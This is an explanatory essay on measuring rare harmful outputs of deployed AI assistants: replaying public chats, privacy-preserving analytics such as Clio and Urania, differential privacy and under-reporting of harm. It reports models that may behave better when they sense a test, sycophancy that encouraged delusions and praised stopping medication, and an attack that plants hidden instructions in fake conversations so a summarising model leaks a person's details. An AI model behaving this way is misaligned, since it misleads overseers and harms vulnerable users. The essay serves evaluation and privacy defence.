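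Both counts could still be too low. Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 5,200 tasks. If that awareness prevented serious misbehaviour in just 1% of them, Astra's true count would be about 86 instead of 34. A model may also be aware of a test without any sign of it in its written reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own artificial scenarios and found awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model was set to reason. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave.

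### A version for outside auditors

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

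Replaying conversations that are two or three years old works surprisingly well. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested more models and found that replaying WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a similar rate to real use, even though the original conversations were with models that predate the behaviour. An auditor could therefore use old conversations to find failures specific to a new model.

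Individual forecasts can be much worse than the average. About 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about one to 110. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. People who knew their chats would become public may also have avoided the subjects where a bad answer would matter most.

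Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. It may matter more that OpenAI replayed WildChat through the full system that serves its users, including safeguards, because an auditor who pays for access to the model alone might measure something different.

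WildChat allows comparisons between models from companies that would not share private conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a tool Anthropic built to test models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them in nearly the same order. This might mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts.

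They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Using a different judge hardly changed the models' ranking, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, so it could share the bias. Only the other companies can check whether WildChat predicts their models' real rates, because that requires their users' private conversations.

### Harm that develops between a user and a model

Replay works well for failures like the bromide answer, where a single reply causes the harm. It works much less well for harm like Allan Brooks's, which built up over a long conversation. In a replayed conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier assistant replies, and the user's messages respond to those. The new model writes only one reply, and replay can't show how the user would have responded to it.

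Suppose that, with the old model, one reply in 10,000 goes to someone who has become convinced of a delusion, and that the new model would encourage the delusion in 10% of those replies. The replay would give an estimate of one harmful reply in 100,000. But if the new model flatters people more from the start, it might make such conversations three times as common. The real rate would then be three in 100,000, even though the replay correctly measured how the new model responds in the old conversations.

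OpenAI simulated several turns, but its estimates did not meaningfully improve. This is somewhat reassuring about the average conversation, but the experiment was preliminary, and the graders in the main study judged only the final reply. The small error from changes in prompts is also reassuring, since people who reacted differently to GPT-5.4 would have written different prompts. But the team measured real use only from 7 to 21 days after release, so it would have missed a dependence that took two months to develop.

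Replay had mixed results in the categories closest to this kind of harm. It missed most of the rise in emotional reliance, and the published figures don't show whether users' reactions to the new model contributed. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected slightly fewer such replies than from GPT-5.2, but there were two and a half times as many.

The ChatGPT replays left out temporary chats, API traffic, business accounts, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and every conversation with an attached file, which might be a blood test or a photo of a medicine label.

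Sample size also limits what replays can detect. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If the assistant writes five of the ten messages in each of the example service's conversations, one harmful output per 100,000 conversations is one per 500,000 replies. A replay of 200,000 replies would contain no harmful outputs about two times out of three, and estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 48 million replies. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and correcting for the imbalance, much as in importance sampling, but they haven't tried it.

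A search for unknown problems has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new type of misbehaviour. The team designed the audit to detect any type that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, assuming the search catches every type that appears ten times or more. On the example service, which sends 5 billion replies a week, a new failure could occur more than 140,000 times a week and still fall below that threshold.

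Some failures show up only in the user's later messages, such as an objection that the answer was wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to look for these reactions in real conversations. This can reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but only after people have received the bad answers.

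## Counting harm without exposing private conversations

Random audits and replays both use private conversations, often about people's health, money or relationships. A developer can intrude less by having a model read the conversations and showing staff only summaries or totals. This works well for counting a harm that someone has already defined, but much less well for finding a new one, because the rules that protect individuals' privacy also hide isolated cases.

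### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without staff reading their conversations, and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A small, cheap model reads each conversation in a random sample and writes a short description of it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
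2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads some of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

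To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set covering 18 worrying topics, such as dangerous home medical procedures. The drop may be partly because Claude tended to avoid writing realistic examples. In a privacy test, about 10% of 5,000 real conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the short descriptions and none of the final summaries.

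These tests measured whether Clio could identify a conversation's topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the accuracy figures don't apply to questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt. For example, identifying a question about salt is much easier than detecting that Claude's answer would poison the user.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 to analyse 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. At that price, analysing the 9.6 million conversations needed to estimate the example service's rate to within 20% would cost about $4,700. Analysing all one billion weekly conversations would cost about $490,000 a week.

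### Why isolated cases disappear

The minimum group size protects people's privacy because a summary of a one-person group would describe that person's conversation. But it also removes the cases that a search for rare harm is meant to find.

Suppose the developer of the example service runs Clio on a million conversations and discards groups smaller than 50. The sample would contain about ten harmful outputs. Even if all ten recommended bromide and Clio put them in a group of their own, the group would be too small to keep. The developer would need a sample of about 5 million conversations for such a group to reach 50 on average. If the harmful outputs were spread evenly over ten subjects, the developer would need about 50 million for each subject's group to reach that size.

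The harmful outputs might not form a group. A question about replacing chloride would probably be grouped with hundreds of others about low-salt diets, and the summary would describe what most of them had in common. The minimum number of accounts also excludes harm that builds up in one person's conversations. Someone in Allan Brooks's position might have hundreds of conversations about the same delusion, all from one account.

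Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". When Anthropic investigates misuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. This has exposed networks of accounts generating spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules. Clio still relies on many conversations resembling each other, so a lone bromide answer could go unnoticed even with these protections off.

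### Discovering a harm and counting it

Grouping is most useful when nobody knows what to look for. After Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic used Clio to look for problems that its tests had not anticipated. Researchers have also used Clio to study whether conversations with Claude weaken people's own judgement.

Once someone has defined a harm, the developer can count it without grouping conversations. A model can answer the same yes-or-no question about every conversation, such as whether the assistant recommended swallowing something poisonous, and software can add up the answers. Staff see only the total, such as ten in a million conversations, without seeing summaries of those ten.

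Anthropic recommends fixed categories like this for measuring how common something is. Two runs of Clio on the same data produce different groups, so a group's size partly reflects chance. Open-ended questions can also exaggerate harm. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will report something wrong in all of them, and may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". The question needs to allow the answer that nothing went wrong.

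A private count is harder to check, however. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations. Badly worded questions could produce misleading categories, and the errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked there failed on the Claude conversations.

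When harm is rare, a grader's false alarms can far outnumber the real cases. Two-phase sampling would correct for this, but it requires careful reviewers to read some of the conversations. A developer could ask a random sample of users for permission, though those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Otherwise, a few authorised staff have to read some conversations without asking the users.

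### How summaries can leak

In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested how easily summaries of grouped conversations reveal personal details. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other secrets in 3,000 artificial conversations, then grouped the conversations and summarised each group. When the summaries quoted example conversations, secrets leaked from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

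Mehta then discarded groups smaller than 25 and used software to delete text that looked like an email address, phone number or planted secret. Nothing leaked, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. Mehta tested the two defences only in combination, so the result doesn't show how much each one helped. The test was also easier than real use because the software was set up to recognise the format of the planted secrets. It can't catch a description such as "the only dentist in the village", which has no fixed format. Clio doesn't quote conversations, so the 50 leaks are weak evidence about Clio itself.

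*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests a more direct attack on a copy of Clio. The attacker knows a few facts about someone and plants fake conversations that resemble that person's. If the fake and real conversations end up in the same group, the group is large enough to publish, even though it contains only one real person. Instructions hidden in the fake conversations then tell the summarising model to reveal that person's details.

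Annamalai and colleagues invented 100 patients and mixed their conversations with 1,000 from WildChat. The attacker knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease. Guesses based on those facts alone were right 22% of the time. With Clio's summaries, the best attack was right 39% of the time when Clio ran on Claude models and 81% when it ran on Qwen models. In another version of the attack, the attacker guessed only when a summary matched the patient and named a disease. When Clio ran on Claude models, this version produced guesses for 17% of patients, all of them correct.

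Larger samples made the attack harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of patients when their conversations were mixed with 1,000 others, but for only 2% when they were mixed with 100,000. The final privacy check approved all 163 summaries that had given away a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score, partly because they contained no names.

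Anthropic considers the attack impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations, and staff review the summaries before release. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's published results, but the team identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the Imperial audit didn't test this kind of attack.

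Random sampling seems to be a stronger defence than secrecy about dates. If a study sampled 250,000 of the example service's billion weekly conversations, an attacker would need to plant about 196,000 to get 49 into the sample. The victim's conversation would also have to be in the sample, which has a one in 4,000 chance. An attacker willing to expose any one of thousands of people would have better odds, though, and a system that analysed every conversation would not have this protection.

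### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about one person. A system achieves it by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. For any two sets of data, x and x′, that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

P(result from x is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(result from x′ is in E) + δ.

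A smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε is 1 and δ is zero, including someone's record can make any result at most e (about 2.7) times as likely. A nonzero δ allows a small probability of exceeding that limit.

Suppose a trusted party counts how many of the example service's users received a harmful output in a week. Each user counts once, so one person can change the total by at most one. To achieve ε = 1, the party adds a random positive or negative whole number, or zero, to the total. Each value is e times less likely than the value one step closer to zero. If the true total is 10,000, the published figure would be between 9,998 and 10,002 about 93% of the time.

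If users don't trust anyone with their answers, each person's device can add the noise instead. In the simplest method, called randomised response, the device reports the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. For ε = 1, that is 73.1% truth and 26.9% lies. With N users and R reports of "yes", the estimated number of people affected is

(R − 0.269N)/0.462.

This is the same Rogan-Gladen correction, with a sensitivity of 73.1% and a false-positive rate of 26.9%, but here the developer knows both rates exactly. Among 100 million users, about 26.9 million would report "yes" even if nobody had received a harmful output, with a standard deviation of about 4,430. The 10,000 people affected would add only about 4,620. Dividing 4,430 by 0.462, the difference between the two rates, gives a standard error of about 9,600 people, nearly as large as the true total. For a 95% margin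 of error of ±20%, harmful outputs would have to reach about 94,000 users, or one in 1,060.

Publishing a new total every week makes this worse, because the values of ε add up. If 52 weekly totals have to share a yearly ε of 1, the errors grow:

| | Standard error if a trusted party adds noise | Standard error if each device adds noise |
|---|---|---|
| One total at ε = 1 | 1.4 people | 9,600 people |
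| Each of 52 totals sharing ε = 1 | 74 people | 520,000 people |

With a trusted party, protecting privacy therefore reduces accuracy very little. If each conversation counted once, an audit that found 96 harmful outputs in 9.6 million conversations would have a margin of error of ±20.0% without noise and ±20.2% with it. Noise becomes a problem when the developer divides the cases into too many categories. If the 96 cases were spread over 50 types of harm, most types would have about two, and the noise could easily turn two into zero or four.

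### Why new categories still need a minimum size

Adding noise to the counts can replace the minimum group size only if the developer chooses the categories in advance. If "recommended bromide" is already on the list, a published count of one reveals little, because noise could have produced it from zero. But if the label appears only because a model found it in someone's conversation, the label reveals that the conversation took place. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google's analytics system for data from users' devices treats categories chosen in advance differently from those found in the data.

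The system therefore withholds a new label until its noisy count is high enough. In *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, a June 2026 talk about the same system, Tandon gives the example of a model that sorts voice recordings by subject. The system releases the counts for reminders and business meetings but withholds the count for an alien encounter.

The minimum can be lower than 50. Suppose each user contributes one label, ε is 1, and the developer accepts a one-in-a-billion chance of revealing a label that applies to only one person. The standard calculation then gives a threshold of 1 + ln(500,000,000), or about 21 people. A failure that has poisoned one man would still fall far below that threshold, but his case could be included in a count of poisonous advice if someone had thought to request one.

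Urania, which Liu and colleagues developed at Google, applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. It adds noise when it groups conversations and again when it measures the size of each group. A model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, so an instruction planted in a conversation can't reach it verbatim.

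The groups lose much of their detail. When Liu and colleagues reduced ε for the grouping step from 10 to 2, and tightened the keyword counts in proportion, the share of topics that Urania captured fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Rare topics are likely to be lost most often, though the tests didn't show which topics disappeared.

Urania helped against the Cliopatra attack, even at ε = 25, a very weak privacy setting. With Urania, the attacker's confident guesses against Claude models were right 48% of the time, compared with 100% with Clio. But Urania's privacy guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so someone with 100 conversations has much weaker protection than someone with one.

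### Secure hardware

The trusted party's total was off by one or two people, while adding noise on each device produced an error of thousands. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposes using secure hardware to get the smaller error without trusting the company. This hardware, called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It also produces cryptographic proof of which program it is running.

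In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, a user's device encrypts the data and attaches a list of the programs allowed to process it. A separate program, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs. A language model inside the hardware classifies each item, and software adds up the answers and adds noise to the totals. Google sees only the noisy totals. Outsiders can inspect the programs' code and check a public log to confirm which versions the system uses.

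The public rules fix the amount of noise but not the question that the model answers about each item. A regulator could therefore confirm that a count of harmful outputs was private without knowing whether the model had used a sensible definition of harm. The hardware can also leak information through the time a program takes or the size of its encrypted files, and Tandon notes that there are known attacks on current hardware.

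Speed is another limit. By June 2026 the system could process about 100,000 items in a batch, using a small model with 4 billion parameters. An audit of 9.6 million conversations would take about 96 batches, and a small model may grade them poorly. Tandon expects faster chips to allow larger models.

Several companies used some form of private analysis in 2026, or had published results from one:

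| System | What it has analysed | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio | Claude conversations | Summaries without private details, minimum group sizes, staff review |
| OpenAI's usage research | ChatGPT conversations | Fixed categories, results only for groups of at least 100 users |
| Google's Urania | Gemini conversations about images | Differential privacy, groups of at least 50 conversations |
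| Google's secure-hardware system | Transcripts from the Pixel Recorder app | Secure hardware and differential privacy |

The largest published use of Urania shows that private counting works for common features. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each of 2.1 million conversations, such as whether the user wanted to remove an object from a picture. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a result at most about 4% more likely. The same method could count harmful outputs, but 2.1 million conversations from the example service would contain only about 21 harmful outputs.

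Companies also run assistants on secure hardware, as in Google's Private AI Compute and similar services from Apple and Meta (InfoQ, 2025). If nobody outside the hardware can read a conversation, there are no transcripts to audit. The developer would have to build the grader and the counter into the protected system from the start.

### Whether monitoring deters people from seeking help

Mehta argues that people may avoid asking an assistant about suicidal thoughts, domestic violence or their immigration status if they fear their questions could appear in published statistics, even anonymously. This is plausible, but Mehta didn't measure it. Tamkin and colleagues also accept that some users may find Clio invasive.

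The Clio paper responds that Anthropic should be open about what Clio does and publish findings that benefit the public. Openness lets people make an informed choice, but it could also deter more people, since few users would otherwise know about the monitoring. A better reply might be that a noisy total can't lead to a call from the police or an alert to a parent. This reply holds only if the developer keeps counting separate from enforcement, whereas Anthropic uses Clio for both research and finding rule-breakers. Users would also have to believe that the two were separate.

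Deterrence would also distort the count. Suppose again that all the example service's harmful outputs go to a small group of vulnerable users, and that half of these users leave because they don't want a model to grade their conversations. Harmful outputs would fall from 10,000 to 5,000 a week, and the developer might conclude that the assistant had become safer. But some of the users who left might have lost a source of help, and others might have switched to a model on their own computer.

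### What deletion makes impossible

Deleting conversations protects people from leaks and curious staff, but it limits what anyone can investigate later. Under a zero-retention agreement, the developer doesn't keep a customer's conversations after responding. Tamkin and colleagues excluded such customers from Clio. If the agreement allowed it, a developer could count harmful outputs in these conversations as they happen, but it couldn't reread the conversations later.

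Suppose the example service deletes every conversation after 30 days. The man with bromide poisoning had been taking bromide for three months, so a conversation from the start of that period would be gone by the time he reached hospital. The weekly totals would survive, but they would include his case only if the grader had already been checking for advice that could poison someone. The developer also couldn't correct old totals if it later discovered that its grader had missed half the cases.

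Secure hardware can make deletion hard to reverse. The system that Cheu and colleagues describe erases its decryption keys after a set time, so not even Google can read the data afterwards. But outsiders can't verify that the system erases the keys on time.

A developer could keep a small random sample of conversations for longer, under strict controls. If it kept 1% of the example service's conversations, it would have about 100 of each week's 10,000 harmful outputs. With careful grading, that would be enough to estimate the weekly total under a new definition of harm to within about 20%. But if a doctor asked what the assistant had told one patient, there would be a 99% chance that the developer had already deleted the conversation.

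## Why most harm goes unreported

User reports avoid one of the privacy problems of monitoring, because the user has chosen to share what happened. But a report arrives only if someone completes several steps, and people drop out at each one.

The example service's users report 1% of its harmful outputs. The table shows one way to arrive at that figure. The shares are invented, and each applies only to people who got past the previous step.

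| Step | Share who get past it | Cases left each week |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output occurs | | 10,000 |
| Notices that something is wrong | 20% | 2,000 |
| Connects it to the assistant | 50% | 1,000 |
| Knows where to report it | 40% | 400 |
| Is willing to disclose the conversation | 50% | 200 |
| Finishes the form | 50% | 100 |

The shares average 42%, but their product is only 1%. Simplifying the form so that everyone finished it would double reports to 200 a week. Even if the last four steps worked perfectly, the developer would hear about only 2,000 of the 10,000 cases.

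Some failures are much easier to notice than others. Suppose half of the harmful outputs are obvious and 38% of people notice them, while the other half are subtle and 2% notice. The average is 20%, but about 95 of every 100 reports would concern obvious failures. Complaints on social media may therefore not reflect how common each problem is. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) analysed Reddit discussions of seven chatbots and found that people most often complained about unreliable performance. That may be the most common problem, or it may just be the easiest to notice.

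### Where people drop out

The man with bromide poisoning knew that something was wrong, but he blamed his neighbour. Other people don't notice any harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations in which Anthropic's Claude confirmed a user's false beliefs and the user seemed to have acted on them, for example by ending a relationship. Most of these users still held the beliefs and expressed no regret, so they had no reason to report harm.

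Trained professionals also miss cases. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed health workers about suspected side effects. Of the 55 who had never reported one, 43 said they had never recognised one.

People who do recognise a problem may not know where to report it. About a third of health professionals in Ethiopia don't know how to report a drug reaction, according to Hailu and Mohammed (2020) in *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia*. Patients are often unaware of reporting systems or confused by them, according to a review of 21 studies summarised in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*. For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users. Four of the five inexperienced users hadn't known that they could give ChatGPT feedback when it got something wrong. They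 were talking about ordinary mistakes, but someone who doesn't know how to correct a chatbot is unlikely to know how to report one.

It is unclear how many people don't report harm because they don't want to disclose the conversation. Someone who has asked about suicidal thoughts or an abusive partner may be most embarrassed to share the messages that would be most useful as evidence.

Reports that do arrive are often incomplete. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that drug reports contained information for only 30% of the available fields in the Canadian and American databases, 40% in the British one and 51% in the Danish one. These figures don't show how many people gave up before sending a report.

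### What medicine has measured

Researchers measure under-reporting of drug reactions by searching intensively for cases, for instance in hospital records, and checking how many were reported to the official system. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the rates ranged from 82% to 98%.

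That range greatly affects any estimate of the true number of cases from reports. If 82% of cases go unreported, each report represents about 5.6 cases, and if 98% do, each represents 50. A developer who received 100 reports a week and applied these figures would estimate between about 560 and 5,000 harmful outputs, but the example service has 10,000.

Severe reactions are not reliably reported more often than milder ones. The table shows Hazell and Shakir's medians, converted to the share of reactions reported, and three results from a more recent review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

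| Reactions | Share reported | Cases per report |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds, median of 37 studies | 6% | 17 |
| More serious, five general-practice studies | 20% | 5 |
| More serious, five hospital studies | 5% | 20 |
| Specific serious reactions to specific drugs, 19 studies | 15% | 7 |
| Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, Canada | 4% | 25 |
| Severe skin reactions, one Australian centre | 71.6% | 1.4 |
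| Anaphylaxis from drugs other than antimicrobials, 80 patients | 47.5% | 2.1 |

The two results on severe skin reactions differ by a factor of 18. The Canadian figure covers 674 cases nationwide, while the Australian one covers 81 patients at a single centre, where a few conscientious doctors could make a large difference.

The records used to measure under-reporting can also be incomplete. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Britain's Yellow Card reports with hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number in the hospital records. A figure above 100% suggests that some cases were missing from the hospital records or classified differently. Under-reporting seemed less severe for fatal reactions, but the figures still ranged from 7% to 168%.

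Reporting also changes over time. Reports about a new drug often peak in its first couple of years on sale and then decline, a pattern known as the Weber effect, though not every drug follows it. Publicity can change reporting much faster, as in New Zealand, where reports about a thyroid medicine rose sharply after the news media covered complaints about its new tablets, although the active ingredient was the same. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* notes that reports to the European database also rose after new legislation took effect in 2012, mainly because patients, relatives and other non-professionals sent in more non-serious cases.

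Nobody has made a comparable measurement for AI assistants, because there is no list of known harmful outputs to check reports against. *Feedback by Design* reports that a search of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations found feedback from users in fewer than 4%, and much of it was as vague as "wrong". These figures cover all conversations, so the rate could be higher or lower when an answer is harmful.

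### Ratings that favour harmful answers

Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users may give a thumbs-up to a potentially harmful answer. Anthropic researchers used a model to grade more than 500,000 rated Claude interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For each of the three kinds of distortion, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline.

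Users gave lower ratings once they had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it. Conversations with signs that a user's actions or value judgements had already been distorted got fewer thumbs-up than the baseline. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations favourably.

This result is a good reason not to treat approval as evidence of safety, but it doesn't prove that people prefer being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Anthropic also warns that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that they tend to rate unusually good or bad conversations.

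Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 80% of all the conversations they rate, but to 90% of the harmful ones. Harmful conversations would then be half as common among the thumbs-down conversations as among all rated conversations. A safety team that read only thumbs-down conversations would find fewer harmful ones than a team that read the same number of rated conversations picked at random.

### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

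User ratings can contribute to a problem as well as hide it. An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

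Before release, OpenAI's new model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Four employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) said these users were also more likely to come back every day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

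Users started posting examples almost at once. ChatGPT told one person that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Another described saving a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of several animals, and said ChatGPT had praised the decision, as Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. In a more worrying post, one person said they had told ChatGPT that they'd stopped taking their medication, and that it had replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey."

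OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model wasn't behaving acceptably, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

It was so quick because many people saw the same fault. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and anyone could reproduce the problem by proposing a silly idea. If a fault affects all 100 million users of the example service and one in 100,000 of them posts about it, there will be 1,000 posts. If it affects 10,000 users and they post at the same rate, there will probably be none.

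Less obvious harm took longer to address. In March, people had emailed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to say they'd had incredible conversations in which ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe. These emails were an early warning, but the senders were delighted, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The version OpenAI restored in April was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic, and a less flattering default model didn't arrive until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died.

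### Aggregated individual reporting

Serious faults that people are unlikely to share as funny screenshots need a more deliberate reporting process. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes one in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. An administrator decides in advance what kinds of findings would lead to action, and combines the reports over time to work out how the AI system is failing.

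The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer can check reports against its own data and withdraw a bad update, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outsider can apply public or legal pressure, but it sees little beyond what people report.

Dai and colleagues mainly argue that user reports can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. Users can report something because it felt wrong, without the definition of harm that a grader in a random audit needs. They also know things that a developer doesn't. For example, a doctor who uses an AI program to write up appointments might notice that it makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. One such report could be a fluke, but 30 similar ones would suggest a fault in the program.

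Dai and colleagues also argue that handling each report separately wastes much of its value. America's consumer finance regulator passes complaints to the banks concerned, which must respond. They know of no enforcement action that came from studying those complaints together, although outside researchers have found worrying patterns in them. VAERS, the American vaccine reporting system, instead looks for reactions that people report unusually often. Its reports helped show that the risk of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid vaccination was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think earlier analysis by age and sex would have revealed this sooner.

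Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they are less useful for finding a specific fault in one assistant. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their full definition.

The proposal has limits, many of which its proponents acknowledge. Reports can't show how common a problem is without information about overall use. People may not take part, and different groups report at different rates. Outside projects often depend on charitable funding and can end when it runs out. Combining reports also doesn't help people who never realise that an answer harmed them, and in the example service these people receive 80% of the harmful outputs.

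### Ways to get more reports

A button beside each answer shows users where to report and can attach the transcript automatically. Claude's thumbs buttons share the full conversation with Anthropic, though not the user's identity. But convenience alone doesn't produce many responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google software developers who could rate every answer from a coding assistant. The developers rated only 0.6% of turns, and about 2% of conversations contained a rating.

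Nam and colleagues had a model judge the mood of users' replies. It found positive or negative feeling in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as had ratings. In a check of 150 messages, the model agreed with human reviewers 75% of the time. This method could help find frustrated users, but Nam and colleagues point out that someone can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

Prompting people for feedback may help. *Feedback by Design* also describes FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface with six features that help people explain what went wrong. Twenty people each completed one task with it and one with ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. But these volunteers were trying to get a task done, so the result may not apply to people deciding whether to tell a company about a private crisis.

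For sensitive conversations, a report button could let people choose which messages to send. More people would probably report problems this way, but the developer might not see the earlier messages that explain a bad answer.

A developer could also pick users at random and ask them a week later whether an answer had caused any problems. Three of the five inexperienced users interviewed for *Feedback by Design* said ChatGPT had never asked them for feedback. The delay might also help, since Anthropic's ratings fell once people regretted what they had done. With random selection, the developer would also know how many people it asked.

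Because harmful outputs are rare, a survey of random users could produce far more false reports than real ones. If the example service asked a million users, about 100 of them would have received a harmful output that week. If 20% of people replied, and 20% of the affected users who replied had noticed a problem, the survey would find about four real cases. If one in 1,000 of the other people who replied wrongly blamed the assistant, the survey would also collect about 200 false reports. Asking only people who had discussed something risky, such as stopping a medicine, would increase the share of reports that were real.

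Relatives and clinicians can report harm that the user doesn't recognise. A wife may realise that her husband is delusional while he still thinks he has made a great discovery, and doctors connected the bromide poisoning to ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues suggest accepting reports about a pattern over several weeks, even without a transcript. The developer would find such reports harder to check, though, and the user may not want anyone to share their conversations.

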